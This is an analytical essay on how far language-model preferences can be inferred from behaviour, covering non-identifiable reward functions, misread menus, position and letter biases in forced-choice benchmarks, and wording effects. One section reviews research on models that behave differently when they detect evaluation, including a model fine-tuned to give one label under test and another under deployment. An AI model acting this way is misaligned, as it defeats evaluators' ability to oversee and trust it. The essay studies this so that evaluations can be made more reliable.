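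A very short program can compute the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each pair in the table can be built from the policy with only a few more instructions. The fixed rule returns the policy whatever the rewards are. For the maximiser, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward. The minimiser needs two extra minus signs. All three pairs are therefore close to the shortest possible length for a compatible pair.

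A pair that matched our ordinary judgement of a person would probably be longer. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of their social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is a mistake, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices but not how much of each is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person, so no simple rule can derive them from the policy. They call this step a conjecture.

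The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour works by storing goals and planning for them, a reasonable pair could be about as short as the three in the table. Even then, simplicity would not single out the reasonable pair. The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair adds almost nothing to its length.

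Complexity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the right pair in a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was right. Measuring complexity by running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the fixed rule, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but still allows combinations that follow a fixed rule in some situations and maximise a reward designed to fit the policy in others.

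Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer preferences from behaviour, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observing behaviour can't supply these. People routinely judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. An example would be "a random number should not affect what you pay for chocolate". The paper doesn't list the assumptions, but an appendix sketches how the labelled steps of an agent's algorithm could reveal its goal, provided the labels mean what they seem to mean.

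The problem is much more manageable once the observer has fixed a planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which reward functions remain possible under each of the most common planners. It also gives conditions on how far an agent's real behaviour can depart from the assumed planner before the inferred reward function is wrong. These conditions are probably the more useful result for language models, since a simple planner is unlikely to describe such a model exactly.

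### When the system misreads the menu

An observer who is wrong about an agent's options can misjudge its preferences even if the agent has an ordinary planner. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Freedman, Shah and Dragan with an early study of this mistake. In *Choice via AI* (2026), Kops and Tsakas build a theory in which the agent itself is wrong about its options.

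Their agent is an AI adviser that receives a menu $S$ and makes a recommendation $c(S)$. It uses an interpretation operator $I$ to replace the menu with an interpretation $I(S)$, then recommends the option in $I(S)$ that it ranks highest. The user sees only the recommendation. An interpretation can leave out options that are on the menu and add options that aren't. For example, if a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, the adviser might pick one from a political science journal because it reads "economics" too broadly.

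Kops and Tsakas impose one condition on the interpretation, which they call monotonicity:

$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; I(S) \subseteq I(T)$$

If the adviser considers an option on one menu, it also considers that option on any longer menu that contains the first. Suppose it recommends the money from a short menu and the ten people from a longer menu that contains the short one. It considered the money on the short menu, so it also considered the money on the longer one, where it recommended the ten people instead. It therefore ranks the ten people above the money.

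Kops and Tsakas's test for the whole theory, No Shifted Cycles, requires that comparisons of this kind never form a loop. For distinct options $x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}$ and menus $S_i$, each contained in a longer menu $T_i$, if $c(S_i) = x_i$ for every $i$ and $c(T_i) = x_{i+1}$ for $i = 1, \dots, n$, then $c(T_{n+1})$ must not be $x_1$. In the smallest violation, which uses two pairs of menus, the adviser switches from the money to the ten people as one menu grows, and from the ten people to the money as another grows. Kops and Tsakas prove that an adviser's recommendations fit some monotonic interpretation and some strict ranking if and only if they pass this test.

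Passing the test doesn't determine the ranking. For example, an adviser might have three possible options: ten people saved, a sum of money, and a parrot fed. It recommends the money when only the money is on the menu, and the ten people from every other menu, even the one that lists only the parrot. These recommendations show that it ranks the ten people above the money, but the parrot could rank first, second or last, because the adviser may never have considered it. The recommendations therefore identify only part of the ranking, and Kops and Tsakas point out that such an adviser can agree with a user on every recommendation without sharing the user's preferences.

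Forced-choice benchmarks provide even less information of this kind. Every menu has two options, so no menu contains another, and if monotonicity is the only assumption, any ranking fits any set of answers. To see why, let $m$ be the lowest option in a given ranking. Suppose the system reads each pair as containing only $m$ and the option it picked, each single-item menu as containing only $m$, and each larger menu as containing everything. This interpretation is monotonic, and the system always picks the highest-ranked option in its reading of each pair. The interpretation is absurd for most models, but an evaluator needs other grounds to exclude it.

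Kops and Tsakas recover the full ranking by assuming "double monotonicity", which adds the condition that $I(S) \subseteq I(T)$ only if $S \subseteq T$. The adviser can then misread options only by swapping them consistently. Menus with one item show which options are swapped, and menus with two show the ranking. A comprehension check, in which the model restates what each option says, serves roughly the same purpose as a single-item menu.

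Even ordinary monotonicity is a strong assumption for a language model, because an extra option may change how the model interprets the others. A model might take a choice between lives and money as a test of whether it gives the socially acceptable answer, but take the question as a joke if a parrot is added as a third option. Kops and Tsakas expect training to teach systems the basic logic of longer and shorter menus, but they have no experiments showing that it does. Their theory also assumes that the adviser gives the same answer every time, which models sampled at temperature 1 don't do.

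### When the system can tell that it is being tested

An evaluator may describe the options correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion if the system responds to signs of being tested. Santos-Grueiro studies this possibility with what he calls the indistinguishability set. For a testing procedure $E$ and a hypothesis $\theta^*$ about the system, it contains every hypothesis that is behaviourally equivalent to $\theta^*$ under that procedure:

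$$\mathcal{I}(E, \theta^*) = \{\theta : P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta^*}(D) \text{ for all } D \in \mathcal{D}_E\}$$

The procedure identifies $\theta^*$ only if nothing else is in the set. His Theorem 1 says that there will be something else in it under three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour on a finite set of interactions.
- The hypotheses include systems whose behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the style of the prompt.
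- Some pair of hypotheses agrees on everything the test covers and diverges elsewhere.

The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, because the test can't separate such a pair even without a signal. The signal matters because it gives a system an easy way to behave differently outside the test, which is a reason to believe such pairs exist.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in later use do. The robust agent avoids lava everywhere, while the conditional agent avoids it when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 test episodes, the robust agent failed in 0.009% and the conditional agent in 0.008%. In later use, the robust agent's failure rate was 0.024% and the conditional agent's was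 48.4%.

He then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, to behave this way by printing a "refuse" label when told in its standing instructions that it was under evaluation and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. About 1,500 examples were enough. With the wording used in training, the model printed the right label for every prompt in a held-out set. When he paraphrased the instructions, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It printed no valid label in two thirds of the cases, and printed "comply" in only one.

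The demonstration shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model whose behaviour on an announced test reveals nothing about the rule it follows elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to argue that a natural bias towards simple rules won't prevent such models from arising. That goes too far, because he trained the model directly on the conditional rule, and developers who don't do so may not get such a model. The paraphrase results suggest that the model had learned to react to a few particular phrases and had little grasp of what an evaluation is. Evaluators could also have caught it with a very simple behavioural test, by giving it the deployment instructions and checking the label.

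Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need access to a model's internal states. His theorem supports a weaker conclusion, that they need to break one of its assumptions. Internal states are one way to do this, if the rival hypotheses imply different internal states on the tested inputs. A wider test is another. He also proves a bound that points to a third way, which is to make the test harder to recognise:

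$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; \mathbf{R})}$$

Here $V$ is the largest possible difference between a behaviour's probability in testing and its probability in deployment. $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much information the system's inputs carry about whether it is in testing or deployment. It ranges from 0 to about 0.69 (using natural logarithms, and taking both settings to be equally likely beforehand). If $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ is 0.02, no behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the inputs fully identify the setting, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the bound does not rule out any difference in behaviour.

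An evaluator can lower this quantity by drawing test questions from real use. But the bound concerns overall frequencies, so it does not rule out a behaviour that occurs only in a rare situation. For such behaviour, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives lower bounds on an evaluator's error that apply when $m\varepsilon$ stays small. Here $m$ is the number of tests and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a given test triggers the hidden behaviour. With 500 tests and a chance of one in a thousand, the evaluator misses the behaviour about 61% of the time.

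### Predicting choices in new situations

With stronger assumptions, an observer can sometimes predict what an agent will do in situations that no test has covered. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how far such predictions can go. Their assumptions are these:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and took whichever decision has the best average outcome according to that model.
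- Its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding.
- The observer has data on the outcome that the agent is maximising.

The running example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its owners are considering using it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original environment, 40% of patients had that level without the drug. All of these patients recovered with treatment 1, and half recovered with treatment 0. Nobody has seen what happens when the drug moves the other 60% to that level, so the AI may believe anything about how they would respond.

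In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that it will fail for all of the 60% and that treatment 0 will succeed for all of them. It then expects a recovery rate of 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The preference gap $\Delta$, which is how much better it expects treatment 1 to do, is −0.4. The general formula for two treatments is

$$\min \Delta = P_1(z, Y{=}1) + P_0(z, Y{=}0) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

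where $P_1(z, Y{=}1)$ is the share of all patients who, under treatment 1 in the original environment, have the relevant blood pressure and recover, and $P_0(z, Y{=}0)$ is the share who, under treatment 0, have it and don't. In the best case for treatment 1 the gap is 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer can't say which treatment the AI will choose.

The result changes if the new situation is closer to the old one. Suppose that 90% of patients had the relevant blood pressure to begin with. Under treatment 1, 80% of all patients have it and recover. Under treatment 0, 30% have it and recover, and 60% have it and don't. The smallest possible gap is now 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4, so the AI will choose treatment 1 whatever it believes about the remaining 10%. Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If it doesn't exclude a decision, some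 set of beliefs fits the data and makes that decision the best one.

The bounds weaken gradually as the assumptions do. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation, the same measure as $V$ above), the smallest possible gap falls from −0.4 to −0.55. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the gap can be anything from −1 to 1, so we can't infer anything about it from the AI's past behaviour.

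The assumption of a causal model has some independent support. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to carry out a wide enough range of long tasks must encode a model of its environment in its policy. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to make its decisions, but Bellot and colleagues need only an agent that behaves as if it does.

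Bellot and colleagues' assumption about the outcome is harder to accept here, because it gives the observer what a preference benchmark is meant to find. They also consider an AI that maximises a proxy for recovery, which can lead to goal misgeneralisation. If the proxy is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the lower bound for treatment 1 drops to −0.64. If nothing connects the proxy to recovery, the bound is −1, and their conclusion is then much the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's, though they reach it by a different argument.

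They also find that behaviour leaves one question almost entirely open, even when their assumptions hold. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the AI believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of another demographic group. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the range of differences in outcome that the AI might believe in, given its behaviour, always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. Behaviour can therefore never show that the AI regards its own decision as unfair in this sense.

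### Assumptions an evaluator can defend

If an evaluator assumes nothing about the planner, even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour rules out no reward function. A finite test also supports no conclusion about untested inputs without assumptions about those inputs. Better benchmarks will not change either result, but some of the assumptions that avoid these limits are quite reasonable.

The easiest assumption to defend is that a system tends to choose what it ranks higher. This excludes the minimiser of $-R$, and it comes close to being part of what "prefer" means. It would be strange to call a state a preference for saving people if it reliably made a model avoid saving them. The assumption does not exclude the fixed rule, because that rule involves no ranking.

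Evaluators can partly test the assumption that a model reads the menu correctly by asking it to restate the options and by offering menus of different sizes. They can make the test resemble deployment by using real conversations and leaving out announcements. They can also test grounding, at least in a model that will state its predictions, by comparing those predictions with what happens. It is much harder to justify the assumption that the evaluator already knows what the system is maximising. That assumption may be acceptable for a program trained on a game's score, but not for a language model whose values are in question.

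A less demanding assumption is that what the model is choosing between is on a short list. Suppose an evaluator has two candidates, the number of lives saved and the approval of the people who trained the model, and writes 20 questions on which they favour different options. Suppose also that the model picks the option it ranks higher about 73% of the time, as softmax gives for a reward difference of 1. If the model picks the option that saves more lives in 15 of the 20 questions, its answers are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable for a model that ranks options by lives saved as for one that ranks them by approval. This is overwhelming evidence for an evaluator who trusts the list. However, the answers are exactly as probable for a model that assigns negative rewards to saving lives and tends to pick the option with the lowest reward as they are for the model that ranks options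 by lives saved, and the evaluator has excluded that possibility only by assumption.

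## Forced-choice experiments: letter, position, wording or content

In the question about the ten people, the letter and position of an option are the easiest candidates to test, because a researcher can change either without changing the outcome the option describes. Wording is harder to test because a paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly. Approval is harder still, because the option that wins approval usually also has the better outcome.

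### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues had 18 open and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. An algorithm used the answers so far to select the pairs likely to be most informative. They sampled each selected pair ten times in each order, which gave 20 answers per pair. If a model picks the parrot nine times when it is option A and seven times when it is option B, the pooled result is an 80% preference for the parrot.

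They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The predicted probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ stands for the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the probability is about 84%. The variances allow for outcomes that a model judges erratically.

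Larger models gave more consistent answers. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Larger models' fitted utilities also predicted comparisons left out of the fit more accurately, and different large models had similar utilities.

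The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates. For $N$ lives saved in country $X$, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and looked for the numbers at which the curves for two countries were level. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

They add that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and they think the choices reveal values that the denial leaves out. But the denial and the choices are both outputs of the same model, produced in response to different questions. A researcher needs a reason to think that the content of the options determined the choices before trusting them more than the denial.

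### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose an investment portfolio by answering with a single token. In some of the questions, both options were the same portfolio, so a difference in content could not explain the choice.

With one-token answers, the softmax formula becomes very simple. If we count only the replies that are "A" or "B", the sum over the rest of the vocabulary cancels out:

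$$P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) = \frac{e^{u_A/\tau}}{e^{u_A/\tau}+e^{u_B/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

The probability that the system picks one label over the other follows a conditional logit, which the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972 to describe how people choose among a few options. That probability depends only on the gap between the two labels' logits and on the temperature. The formula holds whatever produces the gap, so it can't show whether the gap reflects the portfolios or the labels.

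The experiment used 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations (a measure of risk) from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster paired each portfolio with itself and scored the answers with

$$1 - \frac{|P(A)-P(B)|}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always gives the same label. Of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 8B did best with an average of 0.84, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Nine models scored below 0.1, which corresponds to choosing one of two identical portfolios at least 95% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000.

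Choosing by place costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical. To see when it affects a real choice, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open models picked the same place in both orders, meaning that place decided the answer. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons when one portfolo had both a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% when a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% when the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility. Place therefore matters mostly in close calls, which include most of the interesting questions about a model's values.

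The bias is also not a constant that a researcher can estimate once and subtract. For Qwen 3 8B, the average bias was +0.30 logits (towards the first option) on the menus used to estimate risk aversion. On randomly drawn menus it averaged about −0.99, so the model now favoured the second option. Buchanan and Foster avoid relying on a single constant by showing every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two logit gaps:

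$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

Here $\Delta u$ is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". A bias towards the first place adds the same amount to $\Delta u$ in both orders, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A preference for one portfolio remains because it changes sign when the portfolios swap places. The bias may differ between pairs if it is the same in both orders of any one pair.

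Even after corrections for position, the choice between two portfolios depended on which other options were offered. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both should not affect the odds between them. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in those odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and between 5 and 6 for GPT-4o.

Option A always came first in these experiments, so the results don't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of its position. Buchanan and Foster say they also tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. This suggests that position matters more than the letter, but they give no figures for that test.

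### Crossing the letter with the place

Separating the letter from the place takes four prompts. Call the two outcomes $x$ and $y$, and print each one in both places and under both letters:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Follows $x$ | Follows the letter A | Follows the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: $x$ | B: $y$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| 2 | B: $x$ | A: $y$ | $x$ | $y$ | $x$ |
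| 3 | B: $y$ | A: $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| 4 | A: $y$ | B: $x$ | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ |

A model that chooses by content picks $x$ in all four prompts. A model that always chooses the letter A, or always chooses the first option, picks $x$ in two, and a model that chooses at random picks it in two on average. The total number of $x$ choices therefore distinguishes the first model from the other three, but can't distinguish those three from one another.

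To separate them, the researcher has to split the data. When the data are split by letter, the letter-follower picks $x$ in both prompts where $x$ is labelled A and in neither where it is labelled B, while the place-follower picks $x$ once in each half. Splitting by place reverses these results. The coin-tosser shows no difference on average under either split, but the researcher needs repeated runs to see this, because a coin-tosser will give exactly the same answers as the letter-follower in one run out of 16.

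Ordinary counterbalancing uses only prompts 1 and 4. The letter-follower and the place-follower both answer $x$ to the first and $y$ to the second, so no analysis of the answers can tell them apart. Comparing answers between the two prompts would still distinguish them from a coin-tosser, but pooling the answers discards that information, and all three then choose $x$ 50% of the time.

Real models usually respond to a mixture of content, letter and position. Suppose that at temperature 1 the content adds 1 to the log-odds of picking $x$, the letter adds 2 when $x$ is A and subtracts 2 when $y$ is, and the position adds 0.5 when $x$ comes first and subtracts 0.5 when $y$ does. The log-odds are then 3.5 when $x$ is A and first, −0.5 when it is B and first, 2.5 when it is A and second, and −1.5 when it is B and second, so the model picks $x$ in 97%, 38%, 92% and 18% of runs. The average of the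 four log-odds is 1, the effect of the content. The average is 3 when $x$ is A and −1 when $x$ is B, and half the difference is 2, the effect of the letter. The same calculation for position gives 0.5.

With no bias, a log-odds of 1 means that the model picks $x$ 73% of the time. Pooling the counts from prompts 1 and 4 gives 58%, so counterbalancing has removed the direction of the bias but made the preference look weaker than it is.

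In this example, a system counts as a content-follower if it chooses $x$ in all four prompts. It could be choosing $x$ because of the outcome, a familiar phrase in the description, or the approval that $x$ would earn. Listing B above A is also unusual, so an evaluator might prefer labels with no natural order, such as colours.

### Indifference or a hidden preference

Mazeika and colleagues noticed that even the best models sometimes gave the same letter when the two options were swapped. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. They conclude that always answering "A" is a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference when it has to choose.

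Their main evidence is that pooling the two orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting comparisons left out of the fit. This is good evidence that when a model picks the same letter in both orders, the two options have similar utilities. It is much weaker evidence that the model is indifferent, or that the letter expresses anything. A model whose bias towards A outweighs only its small preferences would also repeat the letter only in close calls, and pooling would improve the predictions for the same reason.

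Suppose a model's bias towards "A" is 4 logits and its preference for $x$ is 1. At temperature 1, it picks $x$ in 99.3% of runs when $x$ is option A and in 4.7% when $x$ is option B. The average is 52%, whereas the preference alone would give 73%. With ten samples in each order, there is a 57% chance that all 20 answers are "A", in which case the researcher records indifference. The logit gap between "A" and "B" is 5 when $x$ is option A and 3 when it is option B, and half the difference gives the preference of 1. But a researcher who sees only a few sampled answers can't calculate these gaps.

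Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for such hidden preferences by changing the temperature. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose wall colours for a child's room, with the colours grouped into four tiers of quality. At temperature 0, every model chose the option in the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier, which Mazeika and colleagues would interpret as indifference between the colours. But at temperature 1, the models chose one colour significantly more often than the other in eight of the twelve combinations of model and tier. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile because the order of the options can reverse it.

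The experiment used small, old models, and Mazeika and colleagues already sample at temperature 1, which should expose some fragile preferences. It still shows that a model can keep choosing the same position and also have a preference between the options. Models also tended to pick the first of two good colours but the second of two poor ones, and they did much the same with good and poor job applicants. A learned way of expressing indifference would be unlikely to depend on whether the options were good.

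The problem is more serious when the researcher wants to know how strongly a model holds its values. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, including trade-offs at work, and collected 40 answers to each, half in each order. They summarised the answers with an index of the kind that evaluators use to measure commitment:

$$\text{extremity} = \text{the average over dilemmas of } 2\,|P(v_1)-0.5|$$

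where $P(v_1)$ is the pooled share of answers for one designated side. On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose that side 93% of the time, which contributes 0.86 to the average. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs of each order. Its pooled share was exactly 50%, and it contributed zero, just as a model with perfectly balanced views would.

Won and colleagues call this position lock, although they measure a repeated letter. They count a dilemma as locked if the most common letter is the same in both orders. A model choosing between the letters at random, with equal probability, would meet this condition in about 34% of dilemmas. With 20 choices per order, each order has an 18% chance of a 10–10 tie, and a tie in either order means the dilemma isn't counted as locked. The most common letters match in half of the remaining cases ($0.82^2/2 \approx 0.34$). DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on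 all 18 dilemmas and Opus on 11, both more than chance would easily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, and random choice would produce at least that many about 12% of the time.

These three models also scored as the least committed on the index. Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into this figure, since the index is designed so that a locked dilemma contributes almost nothing to it. The scores on the other dilemmas are more informative. Opus scored 0.34 overall but 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where the letter it chose changed with the order of the options.

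They then reran the three models under different setups. Opus's locked share fell from 61% through a subscription command-line tool to 39% through Anthropic's API, and to 22% when reasoning was also enabled. Its index rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the switch to the API and stayed about the same with reasoning. Enabling reasoning reduced DeepSeek's locked share from 100% to 22% and raised its index from 0.06 to 0.63. An auditor who tested DeepSeek only without reasoning would have reported that it had almost no commitments on these questions.

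Won and colleagues don't claim that the later figures are the models' true values, and it isn't clear that reasoning caused the improvement, since Opus used any reasoning in only 127 of 720 runs even at the highest setting. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain themselves before answering, the position bias grew in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 logits for Llama 3.1 8B. Letting a model reason is therefore not a dependable way to remove the bias, and an evaluator has to measure it in the setup they are using.

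Some comparisons between models remain valid despite position lock. If one model favours the first side of a dilemma by a clear margin and another favours the second side by a clear margin, neither is fully locked on that dilemma, because a locked model would score 50%. By this test, at least 73% of the measured distance between Grok-3 and each of five other models came from dilemmas where the two models really favoured opposite sides. The exact percentages are very uncertain because there were only 18 dilemmas.

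### Adding a neutral answer

The same experiments show that models sometimes refuse a forced choice. Through the programming interface, Opus refused to give a letter in 74 of 720 runs, replying that a single letter would distort the judgement or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused through the command-line tool. In a separate test, Won and colleagues added general instructions like those developers give AI agents, and refusals fell from 85 in 720 to none. An evaluator who sees only the letters can't tell that the instructions have suppressed refusals.

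The obvious remedy is to offer a neutral option. Khan and colleagues added one, and this overturned findings from *Utility Engineering*. The exchange rates help to explain how that could happen.

Suppose that the curves for two countries have the same slope $a$. One life in the second country is then worth

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2-b_1)/a}$$

lives in the first. For a rate of ten to one, $b_2-b_1$ must be $a\ln 10$, or about $2.3a$. If $a$ is 1 and every variance is 1, the Thurstonian formula implies that the model saves people in the second country over an equal number in the first in 95% of its answers. If $a$ is 0.1, it does so in only 56% of its answers, and the exchange rate is still ten to one.

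The rate stays the same because it compares two sensitivities. It shows that changing the country has as much effect as multiplying the number of lives by ten, but both effects could be small. A model with $a = 0.1$ would also choose to save ten people over one person from the same country only 56% of the time. Such a model might well call the two countries equal if it had that option. Describing it as willing to let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person would be misleading, even though the arithmetic is correct.

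But a neutral answer doesn't show what the model is choosing between either. A model that gives no weight to nationality would choose "All lives are equally valuable", but so would a model that gives nationality some weight and cares more about approval, because nearly any rater would approve of that answer. The neutral option adds a safe answer to a question that had none when the only choices were two countries.

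Questions where indifference earns no special approval would be more useful. For instance, an evaluator could add "no preference" as an option in the choice between the car and the money. If always answering "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference, it should choose "no preference" at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000. If it instead picked the car at $3,000 in both orders, its earlier "A" answers had concealed a preference.

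### Rewording the question

Buchanan and Foster also repeated their experiment with different wording. They describe each model's attitude to risk with a utility of the form

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A positive $\beta$ means that the model dislikes risk, and all twelve models had one. With the original prompt, the estimate for Ministral 3 8B was 0.0114. Two rewordings, one of which mainly replaced "choose" with "select" and "options" with "portfolios", each gave about 0.0043.

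The difference is large enough to change the predicted choices of Llama 3.1 8B, for which the estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 across the three wordings. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has a utility of $10-1000\beta$, and one with 5% and 10% has a utility of $5-125\beta$. These are equal when $\beta$ is about 0.0057, so Llama should choose the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under either rewording. The estimates for Gemma 4 varied much less and were all between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

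Khan and colleagues found similar effects in 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They varied whether the answer scale ran from "not at all important" to "very important" or the reverse, and whether they asked for a number or the full text of the answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher comparing a model with people in different countries could reach a different conclusion just by reversing the scale.

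Mazeika and colleagues report much more stable results. They repeated their survey of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, different phrasings of the question and other labels, such as "Red" and "Blue". They also placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The fitted utilities were highly correlated across all these versions.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation over a whole set of outcomes depends mostly on pairs that are far apart, and a model can rank a disaster below a pet parrot in every language while answering inconsistently when two outcomes are close. Khan, Buchanan and their colleagues studied finer differences, often in other models. Claims such as "GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's" also concern particular comparisons, so a high overall correlation doesn't establish them.

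Even a faithful translation can change how often a model reasons before answering. Won and colleagues gave Opus the same dilemmas in Korean and English with the same reasoning settings. Opus reasoned before answering in 150 of 717 runs in Korean and in 562 of 720 in English. A difference between the two sets of answers could therefore come from the language or from the reasoning.

### What the ranking is a ranking of

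A defender of fitted utilities can reply that these problems are minor. If models picked letters, places or phrases at random, their choices would contain more cycles, and utilities fitted to some comparisons wouldn't predict others. The reply is correct about letters and places, since fitted utilities couldn't predict the pooled choices of a model that always answers "A" better than chance.

However, any model that gives each option a score and picks the higher one should show few cycles and make choices that can be predicted accurately, whatever the score measures. A model that always picked the outcome whose description comes first in the alphabet would have no cycles. Given enough comparisons, a utility model fitted to its choices would predict the remaining ones almost perfectly, but the fitted utilities would reflect only alphabetical order.

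The translations rule out the alphabet as an explanation for the ranking, and they make it unlikely that a familiar English phrase explains most of it. The model could still be choosing answers that raters approve of, because an answer they like in English will probably also please them in French. It could also be imitating people. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum later and found that it discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. The model may have its own preference about money and time, or it may be predicting what a person would answer.

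In another test, the larger models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. This counts against crude rules such as choosing by alphabetical order, since it requires some use of the probabilities. The result doesn't distinguish a model that wants the outcomes from one that answers as a sensible person would, because a sensible person would also weigh the probabilities.

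The ranking may also be that of a character the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The correlation between the utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while that between the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump was 0.13. Changing one line of the prompt can give very different rankings from the same network. When the prompt names nobody, the model presumably answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be. The fitted utilities might describe that assistant well without describing what the network would choose in another role.

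A model could even switch between rankings without any change in the prompt. Suppose it ranks three outcomes $x, y, z$ in 60% of runs and $z, y, x$ in the other 40%. Across all runs, it then prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $x$ to $z$ 60% of the time each, so the majority choices contain no cycle. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts 57%, 57% and 63% for these comparisons. It therefore predicts the majority choice correctly in every comparison, although the model's ranking in 40% of runs is the reverse of the fitted one.

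Mazeika and colleagues measure accuracy by checking which option is ahead, so a perfect score on their test would be compatible with two opposed rankings. A single ranking with random noise should make the preference for $x$ over $z$ stronger than the other two, but here all three are equal, which suggests more than one ranking. A researcher could also ask for all three comparisons in one conversation. If the model switches between rankings, its answers should favour $x, y, x$ in some conversations and $y, z, z$ in others. However, a model may also repeat a ranking within a conversation to stay consistent with its first answer.

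## Tests in which a choice carries costs or consequences

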